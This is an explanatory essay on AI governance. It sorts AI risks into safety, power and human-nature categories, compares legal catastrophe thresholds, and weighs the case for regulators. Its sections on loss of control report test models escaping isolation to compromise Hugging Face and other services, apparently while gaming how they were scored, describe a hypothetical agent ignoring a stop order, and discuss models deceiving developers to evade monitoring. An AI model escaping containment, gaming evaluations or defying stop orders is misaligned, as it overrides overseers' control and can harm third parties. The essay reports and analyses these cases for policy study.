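# Human safety, unaccountable power and distortion of human nature as categories of AI risk

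## Three questions about AI risk and the proposals that ask them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company practices meant to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who argue for more of it cite many dangers, and most of the major ones concern one of three questions. Who could be killed or injured? Who holds power, and who do they answer to? What do people become when machines take over more of their thinking, work and companionship?

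Human safety risk is the chance that AI contributes to death, injury or the physical breakdown of systems people need to live, such as hospitals and power grids. Power is concentrated when a few holders gain a large share of the ability to decide what happens to others. It is unaccountable when its holders don't have to explain how they use it to anyone who can judge and sanction them. Distortion of human nature is a change for the worse in capacities or relationships considered central to human life, so a claim of distortion needs to state the baseline it uses for comparison.

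A governance proposal is a request that a government, a company or an international body adopt a rule. A complete proposal has four parts: a danger, a party that the rule binds, the rule itself, and a body able to enforce it. The danger usually comes first and strongly influences the other three parts. Suppose a company trains a model that can design a pathogen. Someone worried about deaths will want tests before release and an authority that can block the release. Someone worried that one company alone controls such a model will want competition law, courts and legislative oversight, because a model can pass every test while its owner remains answerable to no one. Someone who fears that biologists will stop understanding their own field will look to schools, professional training and product design.

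Published proposals follow this pattern fairly well. On 27 March, The Elders (2026), a group of former heads of state and other public figures, released a declaration that starts from a government's duty to protect its citizens. Its signatories ask governments to regulate companies so that profit does not come before public safety. Other proposals start from several dangers and therefore combine different kinds of remedies.

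### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a good example of a mixed proposal because its signatories take up all three questions. The institute, founded in 2014, is a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. A coalition wrote the text over several workshops and met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to ratify it, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the press release that accompanied publication on 4 March. The unusual group of endorsers includes Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They all oppose a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions.

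The text has 33 principles under five headings. Most of those concerning death and injury are under "Keeping Humans in Charge". They require that operators be able to shut down a powerful system promptly, and they bar developers from building systems that replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The signatories also want to prohibit superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

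Two of the headings concern unaccountable power. Under "Avoiding Concentration of Power," the signatories reject AI monopolies, ask for democratic support before AI transforms work and civic life, and oppose development that would irreversibly limit people's agency over their future. Under the heading on the responsibility of AI companies, they say that nobody who deploys an AI system should be able to use it to avoid legal liability, and that after a harm it should be possible to find out why it happened and who is responsible. They also say that companies should have no undue influence over the rules that govern them.

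"Protecting the Human Experience" is mostly about what people become. Its principles state that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, that companies should not stunt children's mental or social growth, and that chatbots should not cause compulsive use through flattery or attachment. A related principle, against enfeeblement (the loss of human skill or judgement through reliance on AI), is listed under "Human Agency and Liberty".

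Several principles don't fit this sorting well. "Humanity must remain in control" seems to be a safety principle, but it doesn't specify which humans. Read literally, it would be satisfied about as well by a ruler with sole command of a powerful system and its off-switch as by a parliament, so the signatories need their separate principles on power to exclude him. The demand that chatbots be tested before release, as drugs are, appears under "Protecting the Human Experience", but the harms it lists include suicidal ideation and the escalation of acute crises, so it belongs at least as much to physical safety. The ban on legal personhood for AI is partly about accountability, since a company could hide behind a legal person that no court can jail, and partly about the special standing of human beings. None of the three questions covers rights over personal data, broadly shared prosperity or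 "genuine value creation" well.

The signatories say little about the fourth part of a proposal, the enforcing body. They want independent oversight with authority to prohibit a system, and criminal penalties for some executives, but they name no agency, statute or court for either. Project Liberty Institute signed with the comment that the provisions on liability and on competition "will need elaboration". The comment appears among the endorsements beneath Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

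For that poll, 1,004 likely US voters answered online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks, and reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, as the institute summarises it, Statement A described AI that serves people under human control and doesn't replace them. It also included limits on concentrated power, safeguards for children and for personal relationships, strong rights to privacy, and a duty on companies to answer for harms. Statement B described fast progress, few heavy rules, safety mainly through engineering and real-world testing, and markets that decide what works. Eighty per cent chose A and 10 per cent chose B. Statement A had the support of 89 per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump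 voters.

The result shows that the package is popular. It can't show which part of the package does the work, because a respondent who cared only about children had the same reason to pick A as one who feared a monopoly. The narrower pairs help a little:

- 77 per cent preferred firm human control, against 11 per cent for giving AI more independence.
- 73 per cent wanted to keep AI from replacing meaningful relationships and to give children extra protection, against 15.
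- 72 per cent wanted AI builders to bear responsibility for harms, against 15 for a narrower focus on negligence and fraud.
- 69 per cent wanted to prevent monopolies and spread the benefits, against 16.

Human control may have a real lead over monopolies, but the other figures are too close to rank. Respondents also rated principles one at a time, with no rival statement, which tends to encourage agreement. In these ratings, the highest figure in the Future of Life Institute report is 85 per cent, for human authority to understand, limit and override AI systems. Hardin gives the top result as 83 per cent, for a different principle. The discrepancy is small, but a poll by an organisation with less stake in the result would be useful, because the institute was polling on its own declaration while running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million for the same cause.

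### Other ways of dividing the dangers

In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026), Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, sorts the dangers into a collapse in fundamental human values, some huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. These categories overlap with the three questions but do not match them one to one. The specific dangers are the design of lethal pathogens and attacks on the computer systems that ordinary life depends on. On the attacks, he cites a warning from the company Anthropic about its model Mythos. Under human values, he asks whether people will still struggle to understand things once machines think for them. He also includes accountability there, as "a core aspect of what it means to be human". His example is the "non-human corporation" that Javier Milei, president of Argentina, has announced. Wolf points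 out that a program, unlike a criminal chief executive, cannot go to prison.

Separating unaccountable power from the distortion of human nature is useful because either can occur without the other, though the separation looks artificial if Wolf is right that accountability is part of being human. For example, a dictator answers to nobody but is still a human being who makes his own decisions, and a child can grow dependent on a chatbot even if its maker obeys every court and regulator.

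Wolf came nearer to the threefold grouping in a column later in June. In the Portuguese version, *É preciso administrar a revolução da IA*, Wolf (2026) writes of great dangers, some of them existential, and then of threats to accountability, the rule of law, democracy and even what it means to be "human". He raises all three concerns but still treats the last two as a single matter of fundamental values, so crediting him with the division would go too far. It is safer to regard it as a grouping that several proposals partly share.

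Wolf's remedy is a partial exception to the rule that the danger a writer puts first determines the institution he proposes. He begins with human values and ends with an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China. Pope Leo XIV had also called for AI to be "disarmed" in his May encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Fortune, 2026). The treaty follows from Wolf's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, and it suits the dangers of pathogens and cyberattacks much better than the danger that people will stop making a mental effort. It might indirectly help to limit corporate power. Wolf cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that the United States leaves its AI companies unregulated largely because of the race with China. If so, it would need an agreement with China before it could regulate them. Wolf himself expects that attempts at regulation will probably fail.

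The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that others had already listed. It draws 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of them into seven domains and 24 narrower entries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions. The domain on system safety includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, and AI that fails under unfamiliar conditions. "Power centralization" covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful systems, and the inequality that results. "Loss of human agency" covers people who hand key decisions to AI and end up disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled". The entry on power addresses how power and benefits are distributed but does not mention whether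 the powerful must answer to anyone. Accountability appears in a different entry, on the difficulty of explaining how AI systems reach decisions.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, presents an older scheme that sorts catastrophic risks by four causes: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organizational risks such as accidents and poor safety culture, and rogue AIs that escape human control. Any of the four could lead to deaths. Concentration of power appears under malicious use, and enfeeblement appears under the AI race, as a result of competitive pressure to hand work to machines. Sorting by cause helps people decide where to intervene but is less useful for deciding what an intervention should protect.

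| Scheme | Death and injury | Power and accountability | What people become | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, in The Irish Times | Cyberattacks, lethal pathogens | Companies without people, mass surveillance, robot armies | Machines that think and create in people's place | Widespread economic and social disruption |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, in Saeri and colleagues | System safety entries; weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization; governance failure | Loss of human agency; overreliance | Discrimination, privacy, environmental harm, AI welfare |
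| Hendrycks and colleagues | All four sources | Mainly malicious use and rogue AIs | Mainly the AI race | Harms short of catastrophe |

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study to ask which of the repository's 24 risks matter most. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to the field. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 members completed all three.

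Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the wording published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the points represented how likely each level was over 2025–2030, "assuming Business as Usual", meaning that nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI. A second scenario assumed that pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards were added. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale. For democratic norms, the example was global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, an arrangement of power that later generations cannot realistically undo.

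The experts rated physical danger and concentrated power almost equally. Under business as usual, mean severity out of 5 was 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 3.47 for power centralization. Their estimated chances of catastrophe were 21.5, 21.0 and 18.0 per cent respectively. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (roughly 12 to 25 per cent for power, 15 to 28 for weapons), so the ratings give no good reason to treat power as the lesser problem. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent and power centralization second with 23.5.

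Risks to human capacities ranked much lower. Loss of human agency was not in the top five for either severity or concern, and overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 for severity. The severity scale may partly explain this. Its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but not skill, judgement or attachment. A panellist convinced that a generation would lose the habit of thinking for itself had no obvious way to record that belief on the scale, unless they expected it to lead eventually to deaths, financial loss or loss of rights. On the question about top concerns, which used no scale, overreliance ranked eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may miss some of what the experts cared about, or that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, but their data don't show which explanation is correct.

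The percentages are less reliable than the order. Many of the experts may have joined because they were already worried, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a much stricter definition of catastrophe (800 million deaths in one tournament). The order also has a weakness. A catastrophe from weapons might mean a million deaths and one from power might mean permanent authoritarian rule, and the researchers concede that these may not be equally bad.

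With pragmatic safeguards, the chance of catastrophe fell to about 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, and to 11 per cent for power. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that guardrails on models may not be enough against market concentration, which may also call for competition policy, labour protections and new governance arrangements.

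### What falls outside the three questions

Bias is the clearest omission from the three questions. A panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave the example of a person who doesn't get a loan because the bank's AI system is biased. Nobody dies, the bank may answer to a regulator, and the applicant's capacities are unchanged. The wrong is the unequal treatment, which an advocate limited to the three questions would have to present as a different kind of wrong.

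Environmental cost is harder to classify. It can threaten human safety indirectly, by damaging the water, food and energy that people need, and the panel gave it a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, the same as weapons. Only 34 experts rated it, but a scheme that counts it only as an indirect threat to safety will probably give it too little weight. Invasions of privacy and the spread of false information similarly often lead to one of the three dangers, but are objectionable even before they do. Job loss affects income, bargaining power and self-respect together, so it doesn't fit into a single category.

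AI systems may also have interests of their own. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about AI welfare but left the answers out of their main charts. They did so because their scale measured harm to people and institutions, and the experts struggled to apply it to machines. The three questions also cover only people, so anyone who thinks an AI system could suffer would need to add a fourth.

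## Human safety: definitions, legal thresholds and safety regulators

Human safety risk is the chance that AI contributes to death, injury or the breakdown of vital systems, so a model can be dangerous before it has hurt anyone. A poisoning carried out with a chatbot's instructions counts, even though a person did the killing. A week-long power cut also counts, even before any resulting deaths have been counted. Fraud and data theft count only if they lead to one of these outcomes. Most legislators also include property damage, and American legislators usually set a minimum level of harm.

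### Misuse, accident and loss of control

If a criminal uses an AI model to break into an electricity company's control room and cut the supply, that is misuse, because a person intends the harm and AI helps to cause it. If the company's own forecasting model misjudges a cold spell and a city loses power, that is an accident, because nobody intended the harm and the engineers can switch the model off once they notice. If an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, keeps changing settings after the engineers have told it to stop, that is loss of control, because the system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't promptly stop it.

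The division is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Checking who has access to a model hinders criminals but does nothing about bad forecasts. A reliable off-switch helps with the runaway agent but not much with misuse, since the criminal may control the switch.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the category differently. Their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, on how AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation, separates harmful human use, autonomous misalignment (roughly, loss of control), organisational failure and competitive deployment. The last two seem better treated as background causes, because a company in a hurry can make any of the three kinds of harm more likely by skipping a customer background check, a test or a safeguard.

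### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the model for much of what followed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation, has the full definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

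- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text published by the State Senate, has almost word for word the same definition. Both definitions exclude information readily available elsewhere, harm to which the model made no material contribution, and lawful activity of the federal government. Because of the last exclusion, a lawful military operation that used a model and killed hundreds of people would not be a catastrophic risk under either law.

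The federal bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress takes its numerical thresholds from California. Politico first reported on the draft on 16 October 2026, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from that report, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. The European Union set no numerical threshold.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported | EU AI Act, "systemic risk" |
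|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure; a "significant impact" on the EU market |
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Source of harm | Four kinds of weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading the developer's control | Open list covering health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
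| What the definition triggers | Duties to assess, publish and report | Power to suspend a model | Duties to assess and reduce the risk |

California and New York use the threshold to determine what a company must consider and document, while Anthropic's draft uses the same figure to determine when the government may stop a model, and replaces "material" with "imminent" (bottom row). A developer could therefore have a material risk to disclose for years without a judge ever having grounds to intervene.

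The numbers come more from bargaining than from a theory of catastrophe. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 people, and the findings in the final law contain no reason for choosing 50. The phrase "single incident" probably matters more than the number. A model that gave fatally bad medical advice to a thousand people, one at a time, would never reach the threshold, and bad advice also isn't one of the three listed acts.

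The law also applies only to some companies. In California and New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft has a similar test, which covers developers with a very large model and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The EU presumes that a model is advanced enough to carry systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

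The European definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is far wider because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to "the society as a whole". *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation and a chain reaction that affects an entire city. A definition this broad makes it hard for a company to tell where its duties end. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, narrows it somewhat. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American definitions have no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

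### An invented attack on a hospital group

Suppose somebody or something shuts down a hospital group's computers for a week. Forty patients die or are seriously injured, and the repairs cost $300 million.

In one version, a criminal pays for access to a frontier model through an ordinary account and directs the attack stage by stage. The developer would not have to report the attack in California or New York, because 40 casualties and $300 million in damage are below the reporting thresholds. Even with 60 casualties, the developer probably would not have to report it, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human supervision and the criminal supervised this attack.

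In another version, the hospital's contractor has set an agent to test the backup system, and the agent ignores an order to stop and then does the damage. Both states also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Neither state defines loss of control, so a developer could dispute whether this case qualifies.

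Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not have blocked the model in either version if it expected 40 casualties. If it expected 60, it could have gone to court, provided it could show that the attack was foreseeable and imminent. The reported wording has no condition about human supervision, so on this point the draft is broader than California's law. With 40 casualties, an expected $1.1 billion in damage would also have been enough, so the cost of the equipment can decide whether officials may act to prevent the deaths.

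Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to even one person's death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Both versions of the hospital attack would meet this definition, although a developer could dispute whether the rented model or the criminal's own software "led to" the deaths. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the drafters wrote the definition for finished products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

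### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts that OpenAI later acknowledged the models had also entered four other services. Nobody reported a physical injury.

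The intrusion was clearly loss of control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, so no person had directed them to attack the company. It is harder to decide whether the intrusion belongs under human safety. The category concerns the chance of injury, and the intrusion is evidence about that chance. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions between aircraft for the same reason. Judged only by its outcome, the intrusion would not belong, because a break-in at a software company is closer to burglary than to injury.

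A near miss supports only part of the case, though. Sienicki and Sienicki require separate evidence for an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover. The intrusion is good evidence that capable agents can escape a test environment and enter other people's systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would get into a hospital's network, or whether staff there would fail to cope.

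The legal definitions fit this case poorly. California's clause on loss of control doesn't apply because it requires death or bodily injury. The only clause that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A prosecutor could try to use this clause, but would have to prove both the deception and the increased risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* points out that none of the recent incidents caused harm on the scale of the thresholds in Anthropic's draft. Under the draft, an official who wanted to stop a model after such an intrusion would have to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

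### The argument for a safety regulator

Most proposals for a regulator depend on four premises: the harm is irreversible, developers don't bear all of it, liability comes too late, and tests can detect the danger in advance. Advocates often don't distinguish between these premises.

The premise has to mean that a single failure could be too large or too permanent to learn from. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because deaths in car crashes are also irreversible and societies still tolerate a good deal of trial and error with cars. The stronger claim is plausible for an engineered pathogen, which nobody can recall once it is spreading. It is much less plausible for most cyberattacks, since networks can be restored. The premise therefore supports strict control over a narrow range of dangers better than it supports general supervision of AI.

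The premise about cost follows from ordinary economics. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the developer's total assets. The expected harm to society is *p* × *H*, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most *p* × min(*H*, *A*). A company with assets of $50 billion that risks a harm of $500 billion bears at most a tenth of the expected cost, even if courts work perfectly. It will spend too little on prevention, even if nobody is reckless. Concern for reputation and the personal fears of staff encourage more spending, but competition between companies can weaken both.

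Liability could prevent harm in advance, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it. By the arithmetic above, this incentive is weaker for the largest harms. A victim also has to trace the harm to a model. The New York law gives private persons no right to sue over violations, and it lets a developer argue that someone else is responsible for a catastrophe. Companies also lobby over how much liability they will face. Fortune's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) covers a dispute between the two companies in spring 2026 over developers' liability for AI catastrophes. The premise about liability is therefore fairly strong, but only for harms bigger than a company could pay for. Lawsuits may be adequate for harms such as a wrong dose or a faulty forecast.

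The premise about testing is the easiest to check against evidence, and the evidence is mixed. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial testing whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, so the trial had very little power to detect a difference on its main measure.

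The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduces success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it). The same kind of models scored well on written biology tests, so such tests can apparently overstate what a novice could do in the lab with their help. Good tests are also slow. This trial took a summer, and developers had replaced the models in it by the time the results came out.

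Tests of computer attacks are quicker and have found more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. Given the same amount of computing power, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, given more computing power, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Developers have released stronger models since. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not conclude that the model could take over a well-defended network.

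Together, these studies give the testing premise qualified support. A regulator could have used the institute's results to predict the growth in attack skills, but not the number of people who would be hurt, which the American thresholds depend on.

A regulator that examines models only before release would also come too late for incidents that happen during testing, as the Hugging Face intrusion did. MeriTalk describes three more in which Claude models reached real systems from external evaluators' environments, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a test was misconfigured. If testing is itself hazardous, somebody has to set rules for it.

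Opponents of a regulator tend to criticise its likely performance more than these premises. The investor David Sacks dismissed the plans of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true but doesn't settle much, because in most of those industries the regulator knows what a safe product looks like, and nobody can yet specify that for a frontier model.

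### What each institution does

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, so the American rules in force are those of the states.

| Measure | Status | Can anyone stop a model on safety grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026; among the enacted state laws by October | No known power |
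| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, the European Commission |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Unveiled autumn 2025; not law | Release depends on taking part in federal tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, summer 2026 | Yes, the federal government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced September 2026 | Yes, a new federal department |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft as of 5 November 2026 | Yes, a federal judge |

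In pre-release testing, testers try to make a model do dangerous things before customers get it. The UK institute does this with companies' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make cooperation compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above the 10^26 threshold would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. They would face daily fines if they released a model without taking part.

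Licensing goes further, because an authority has to give permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a cabinet-level department and pause advanced AI development until the department had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval for each deployment. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies. Sources differ on the date (MeriTalk reports that the bill was introduced on 3 September, while the Associated Press reported its unveiling on the 23rd), but agree that it has not become law. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

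A definition matters even more for a ban than for a reporting duty. The Los Angeles Times describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill summary cited by MeriTalk describes it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary's looser wording could arguably cover models already on sale. Whoever grants licenses also controls who may compete, which is one of the conflicts between safeguards.

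Incident reporting takes less work and is less ambitious. A developer in California has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the European code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Reports let officials notice patterns that no single company could see. The public will see less, because both states exempt the reports from public-records law and publish only anonymised annual summaries.

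Independent audits check whether a company does what it has promised. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that negotiators also removed audits from New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the last amendments on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency rules as the other two states' laws and adds third-party audits of whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would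 sign it. Because these audits test a company only against its own policy, a company with an undemanding policy can pass easily.

Anthropic's draft would also have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't address the main worry about paid auditors, which is that they want to be rehired. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

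Anthropic has a direct interest in that procedure. It cut off access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July because of US export restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Requiring officials to convince a judge first would probably make such restrictions harder to impose. That requirement can be a reasonable protection against arbitrary government and also benefit the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks.

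The European Commission has the strongest power now in law. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that refuses. The Commission can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding, which will probably be the usual outcome. A recall works for a model that runs on its developer's computers but does little about an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

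These bodies have authority only within their own borders, but a pathogen can spread across them. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Under an agreement between rivals, each side would need a way to check that the other isn't secretly training a forbidden model. No inspection system for this exists, but *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes one. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, the developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record. Governments would have to track chip sales so that inspectors knew where the chips were. The method could reveal a large undeclared training run, but it is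 less useful against small ones and can't establish what a finished model will do when someone uses it.

### The objection from resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this effort is misdirected. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation tries to restrict who has dangerous capabilities, through licensing and limits on open models. Resilience makes society better at absorbing harm, whoever has those capabilities.

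They give several arguments against nonproliferation. Knowledge of how to train models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling, so the controls would have to get stricter every year to stay as effective. A model also lacks the context to judge a request. The same persuasive email may be advertising or fraud, and an email filter is better placed to distinguish them than the model that wrote it. Relying on a few guarded models makes the world brittle, because one failure affects everybody. Defenders can also use AI. For example, a software company can use it to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does.

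The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, and the UK institute's caveat supports it, since a model's success against an undefended network is partly due to the lack of defences. The argument is weaker for pathogens, because a software company can send out a fix in days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach people. Resilience against pathogens means screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving ventilation and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures are worthwhile, but none is enough to make a release tolerable.

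Defenders of restriction can also answer that delay has value even if every control eventually fails. If a dangerous capability stays with a few developers for a year, hospitals have a year to prepare. Restriction then allows time to build resilience, and it gives governments a reason to ask whether anyone is using that time. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to about the laws now in force. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which together make up most of SB 53, but they oppose approval regimes like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. The case for licensing depends largely on how long a lead in capability lasts. If rivals can copy a restricted model within a few months, licensing imposes a heavy burden for little benefit.

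### The objection that the bills define danger too narrowly

Brian Merchant, a writer on technology and labour, objected in October 2026 that the industry's own bills define danger too narrowly. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that the bill would not let the government regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and would not cover harms such as AI-powered fraud. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticised Anthropic's internal policies on similar grounds. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle*, she says that the company has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and given too little attention to harm from current technology, such as everyday chatbot errors.

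The threshold in Anthropic's draft limits only the power to block a model, so Mother Jones slightly overstates the point. Covered developers would still have to test their models, publish reports and disclose serious incidents, whether or not 50 lives were at stake. There is a decent case for a high threshold on an emergency power, because officials who could block a product over any foreseeable death could block nearly any product, including most cars.

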